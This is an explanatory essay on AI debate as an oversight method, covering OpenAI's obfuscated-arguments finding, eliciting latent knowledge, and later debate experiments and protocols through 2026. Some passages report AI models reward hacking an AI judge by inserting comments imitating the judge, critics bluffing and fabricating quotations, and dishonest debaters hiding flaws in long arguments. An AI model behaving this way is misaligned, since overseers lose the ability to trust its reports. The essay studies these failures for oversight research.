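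The objection about the work required is separate from the obfuscated arguments problem, since it applies even if debaters find every flaw. But both arise because a network can learn a pattern with little computation and use it at once, while explaining why the pattern holds may take far more steps than the network needed. In debate, the honest side then can't search all those steps for an error, and in the vault example, producing them is impractical.

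Christiano and colleagues also considered letting people adopt whatever picture of the world best predicted the videos, an approach close to imitative generalisation, but decided that this too was insufficient. It left the problem of ontology identification, which arises when the AI system divides the world into quite different things from those people think about. ARC called learning to map between the two pictures the core difficulty. The group then turned from improving the training data to finding ways of favouring the translator when both reporters fit the data equally well, and found counterexamples to those too.

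A solution to eliciting latent knowledge would avoid obfuscated arguments, because the reporter would only have to indicate whether the diamond was there, without defending its answer. But people would have to trust the method used to train the reporter, whereas a debate judge trusts an answer because a capable opponent failed to defeat it. No training method that could be trusted in this way was available.

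### How far the debate finding caused the move

Barnes said the debate experiments ended because the team had built and examined several obfuscated arguments and become "sufficiently convinced that this is a limitation" to move on to other things. The team thought it had fixed evasion and ambiguity by changing the rules, but she said obfuscated arguments would need a completely different approach, and she named Christiano's "learning the prior" as an attempt at one. The December update gives the same account and adds that machine-learning experiments or theory would probably suit the new questions better than further debates between people.

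The debate finding was only one cause. Barnes told Filan that she and, she thought, Christiano mostly did not expect anyone to train AI systems by debate. They expected to use something closer to amplification, and studied debate because it was easier to think about and to try out with people. They assumed that a winning dishonest strategy in debate would correspond to a problem in amplification. On this view, the detailed rules mattered mainly because changing them helped separate superficial problems from deep ones. Once the team had found a deep problem, the rules had mostly served that purpose. Irving, who had invented debate, thought it more likely that developers would use it.

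Barnes also had a worry about machine learning that was unrelated to debate. A network that does well on questions with known answers may have learned to describe the world honestly, or it may have learned to reason about how its trainers give out rewards. Any mistakes in the training answers make the second more likely, just as they make the human simulator more likely in the vault example. Imitative generalisation was meant to address both this worry and the gap that debate had left.

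The dates fit a gradual change. Christiano described "learning the prior" five months after the team first wrote about arguments too long to check, and five months before the December update, which he and Barnes wrote together. The update therefore explained a change of direction that had already begun while both were at OpenAI. Christiano left in early 2021. When Filan published his interview with Barnes that April, she spoke of Christiano as a former colleague who was starting his own research organisation. She was still at OpenAI, working on safety strategy and on small experiments related to imitative generalisation, and left later.

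The finding led fairly directly to imitative generalisation, but its connection with the 2021 report is looser. By then, Christiano and colleagues saw imitative generalisation as one more method that fell short, and their argument against debate did not rely on obfuscated arguments. They also placed their work in a roughly ten-year-old line of research on ontology identification. The aim throughout had been to learn whatever a model knows, and the debate experiments had removed one of the more promising ways to do so.

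### Eliciting latent knowledge since then

Christiano and colleagues expected a year's work to bring them much closer to solving the problem, or at least to understanding why it was so difficult. As of 2026, no generally accepted method meets their worst-case standard. Much of the later work tested existing language models. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023), researchers trained models to give wrong answers in certain contexts, then often recovered the right answers from the models' internal activity with simple classifiers. By 2025, similar classifiers, known as probes, were common in research on detecting deception. Researchers can score a probe only on questions whose answers they already know, so a good score doesn't establish what the probe would report about a fake that no person could detect. Other researchers continued to work on debate, including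 Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026).

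## How well the finding was established, and what later work has added

In her 2021 interview with Filan, Barnes said the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that people could do what the December update described. The researchers had made up some obfuscated arguments, "eyeballed them", and judged that people would get good at producing them with practice. Barnes did not think this should necessarily convince others. She was still pessimistic, and thought the problem made debate significantly less powerful than the team had hoped.

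Her caveat matters more for some parts of the finding than for others. Logic alone shows that an argument can contain a single false step that neither debater can find, and the RSA-2048 debate is a clear example if factoring is as hard as people believe. The pipe debate showed that this can also happen in ordinary physics. The team worried most that a dishonest debater could build such arguments on purpose for a wide range of hard questions, and that claim has the least evidence behind it.

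### Gaps in the 2020 evidence

Barnes and Christiano wrote that dishonest debaters could often create this situation, but they did not say how many debaters tried, how many succeeded or how often the judge then chose the wrong answer. A few successes would not be enough to estimate the rate accurately. For example, a debater using a tactic that works only 37% of the time would still win three debates out of three about 5% of the time.

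The team also did not systematically give its arguments to physicists who had not helped build them. If twenty such physicists each spent an hour on the dishonest tree for the streetcar puzzle and most found the false step, the tree would be stronger evidence of limits in the team's knowledge of physics than of a problem with debate. In a fair trial, some of the physicists would also build arguments for the others to check.

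Nearly all the examples came from introductory physics. An explanation in mechanics is often a series of steps that must all be correct, so one hidden error ruins it. A historian or a doctor may have several separate pieces of evidence for a conclusion, which can survive an error in one of them, and this might make obfuscation harder. But few other subjects have a principle like the conservation of energy that lets an expert quickly reject a long argument. The experiments do not show which of these differences matters more.

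The team also left other researchers little to test beyond a handful of example trees. A more useful collection would contain many sound and unsound arguments, with the location of each flaw recorded. Researchers could then measure how long people or AI systems take to find the flaws, and whether judges can tell which arguments are flawed.

Later papers treat the problem as serious but report no new observations of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that obfuscation "emerged naturally in prior empirical work", citing the December 2020 update. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined how a developer might argue that an AI system trained by debate is safe to use. One of their key assumptions is that the debate rules prevent obfuscated arguments, and their evidence for the problem was the two OpenAI write-ups.

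### Later debates between people

Researchers at New York University and their collaborators ran the main later experiments in which people wrote the arguments, using hard reading-comprehension questions about long passages. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a passage wrote one convincing case for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole passage did no better with the two cases than without them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and judges still performed about as well without arguments as with them.

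These exchanges were too short to test OpenAI's finding. Obfuscated arguments cause problems over many rounds of narrowing, and a debate with one or two turns can hardly narrow.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) allowed longer debates and got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the software marked as genuine so that debaters could not fabricate them. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, but lost a few points for each extra round.

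Judges chose the right answer in 84% of these debates. Their accuracy was 74% in the comparison condition, called consultancy, where a judge talked to a single adviser who had been assigned the wrong answer half the time. The debates were also about a third shorter. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the team introduced consultancy only in June 2023, four months after it started collecting debates.

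Michael and colleagues also looked at why judges went wrong. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts after a debate, or about 7 in every 100 debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. They expected more skilled debaters to make fewer of these mistakes. In consultancy, they attributed 52% of the errors to advisers "obfuscating the relevant evidence", by which they meant keeping it from the judge. An adviser who does that may know exactly which sentence would expose the deception, whereas someone making an obfuscated argument in OpenAI's sense does not know where the flaw is.

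Debates over a hidden text may not provoke the OpenAI tactic. The stories averaged about 28,000 characters, which takes perhaps twenty minutes to read. A debater who suspects a false claim can check the story, and one genuine quotation may settle the matter. The judge lacks the text but can understand it once somebody quotes it. For that reason, the OpenAI team had moved on from such debates to physics.

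The judges in these debates also weighed the two cases as a whole. No rule required them to accept an argument unless the opponent could show a flaw in it, and obfuscated arguments get much of their strength from such a rule. A dishonest debater therefore had less reason to build one and could do better by choosing quotations that gave a misleading impression of the story.

The largest recent study with human judges used AI debaters. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 decisions from people about little-known scientific and technological developments. They chose the judges so that about half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, and each took three turns of at most 100 words. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate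 to 57.6% after it, but did not improve with a single adviser.

This is some evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but a judge who guessed would have been right half the time. The researchers compared judges' answers before and after a debate, and did not set out to test whether a debater could locate the false step in a long argument. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of OpenAI's physics debates with human debaters.

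### A protocol that does not require finding the flaw

Theorists have looked for rules under which an honest debater can win without knowing where the flaw is. In prover-estimator debate, one debater, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each sub-claim is to be true, without having to attack any of them. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

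Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten sub-claims, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true and add that they are never all true together, which is enough to reject the conclusion. To gain from the next round, the prover must show that one of the estimates is wrong. If a judge checks the chosen sub-claim immediately, the scores are as follows.

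| The prover says the 90% estimate is | Score if the sub-claim is true | Score if it is false | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Too high | −0.1 | +0.9 | 0 |

A prover who can only guess where the flaw is gains nothing on average. OpenAI's 2020 rules had let an honest debater express the same doubts, but that debater still had to find the flaw. Under the new rules, if neither side knows where the flaw is, that counts against the prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, averaged over many questions, an estimator can hold a dishonest prover to a low score without using much more computation than the prover. The computation needed grows very quickly with the number of sub-claims in each round, so each round can have only a few.

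However, an estimator can also defeat some true arguments by doubting every part of them a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest argument to be stable. If each sub-claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fairly small number. For an argument of thirty steps that all have to be right, ρ is 30, so a 1% doubt about each step can become a 30% doubt about the conclusion. In their example of a stable argument, the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. Here ρ is 4, so a 1% doubt about each study becomes at most a 4% doubt about the conclusion.

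In a July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues reported that an earlier version had defined stability in a way that made the main proof wrong, and that three of them had found and fixed the error.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. The opponent can win at once by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities calculated from how the sub-claims support the conclusion.

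Suppose somebody claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, when a majority do not. At least 17 of the 66 must then be wrong, so a random pick finds a bad one about a quarter of the time. If the claim were 50 of 99, a single bad paper could overturn the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, the opponent can object that such an argument is too sensitive. These rules make honest play the best strategy on every question, whereas the earlier protocol guaranteed this only on average.

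Li and colleagues also proved that a protocol that can only obtain human judgements one at a time, with no information about how they are related, cannot find the flaws in these arguments with substantially less work than theirs. For arguments in which every step matters, the work approaches that of checking the whole tree. This fits the 2020 team's conclusion that another change to the rules would not be enough. But the proof is about a mathematical model of the judge, and it does not establish how many real questions have only sensitive arguments.

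### Should the theory change minds about 2020?

Barnes praised the technical work when the first version of the prover-estimator debate paper appeared in June 2025, but she did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found it a bit misleading that the title referred to avoiding obfuscation. The July 2026 revision kept the title, though its abstract uses the weaker word "mitigate".

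Jacob Pfau, who worked on debate at AISI, asked her to explain. Theorists call a protocol sound if it rejects false answers and complete if it accepts true ones. Pfau suggested that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness. He expected that, if this was right, the result would significantly change the views of most people who knew about the problem, unless they had already realised this.

Barnes replied that she had always thought of the obfuscated arguments problem as a completeness problem. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but will then also ignore long, honest arguments. The December 2020 update had asked how to tell obfuscated arguments from long, honest ones, and Barnes did not think the new protocol solved the examples given there.

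The theory supports her on that point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol cannot tell true unstable arguments from false ones and rejects them all. The long honest tree for the streetcar puzzle may well be one of them. The result still improves on what the team had in 2020, when an obfuscated argument could force a draw. Under the new protocol, a dishonest debater should expect to score badly, and an honest debater needs to find only one stable argument for the right answer.

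In the same discussion, Barnes went further in doubting the 2020 evidence than she had with Filan. She thought it definitely plausible that her recipe for building obfuscated arguments would fail under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. The honest debaters in her experiments might also have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. In the pipe puzzle, for instance, an honest debater might have combined the perpetual-motion argument with a textbook formula for the speed of a jet and an actual measurement, so that a judge who doubted one of these would still have had the other two.

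Barnes also hoped for a protocol that could recognise when the debaters understand an argument well enough to notice a flaw in it. A mathematician can often tell quickly whether a proposed step in the proof of a primality test is right, but has no such sense of which range of numbers contains a factor. A judge who could tell these situations apart could trust some long, unstable arguments. Barnes added that this still would not reveal all of a model's knowledge, because some of it may have no supporting argument that people can understand.

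Judges in the debates run by Michael and colleagues were 84% accurate, which clearly beats the baseline of 74% but falls short of the very high reliability that Barnes preferred as a standard. The choice of standard affects whether anyone would notice obfuscated arguments, because a tactic that defeated the honest side in one debate out of twenty would be hard to see among the 16% of debates that judges got wrong. Training a model to win would encourage it to learn that tactic and use it whenever possible.

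One of the researchers who wanted to pursue the new protocol agreed with her. This researcher thought experiments since the original debate paper had been too underpowered to detect the problem, and that too little detailed experimental work had followed as a result. The group hoped for more studies with human participants and datasets designed to probe obfuscated arguments.

Pfau proposed one such dataset, in which the debaters would argue about whether a certain textbook uses theorem *Y* to prove theorem *X*, and only they would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so checking each step would not help the judge. The honest debater would have to explain why one proof is more natural than another. Barnes and Christiano had found this kind of knowledge, which comes from experience, the hardest to defend in a debate, and Pfau was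 unsure what independent evidence for it would look like.

### Trained debaters in 2026

By 2026, researchers had trained AI systems to debate, though not primarily to look for obfuscated arguments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied whether debate stops a model from learning to fool an AI judge. At Google DeepMind, they trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems. One copy of the model wrote a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether the final answer was right. In a comparison run, the judge saw the solution without criticism.

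Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge, for example by inserting comments made to look like the judge's own. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed close to that level. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that model and the peak without a critic.

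The critics sometimes won without finding mistakes. In early runs without a word limit, they wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, so the researchers had to limit each criticism to between 50 and 150 words. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics bluffed and made up quotations. In a companion post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledged that a word limit might prevent a critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

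There was little opportunity for obfuscated arguments in these debates, because the judge read the entire solution and no rule narrowed the dispute to one small claim while accepting the rest without checking it. The researchers measured final answers and the judge's verdicts, which do not show how often a critic knew that a solution was wrong but could not find the error.

One side experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes closer to the problem. A critic trained on the correct answers learned to tell accurately whether a solution was right. When they rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. This resembles Barnes's position in the pipe debate, but they suspected that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy. The result would be much the same whether the critic could not find the error or the judge ignored a correct criticism.

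Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models with a prover-estimator game on questions about long texts. Instead of learning to reason truthfully, the models either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou concluded that ordinary training may not reach the honest strategy even when it is the best one in theory. However, they describe a game in which an estimator evaluates competing provers, whereas the estimator in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol is itself one of the two debaters. Their result gives reason for caution about training debaters this way, but it doesn't show whether the models lost track of hidden flaws or found an easier way to score.
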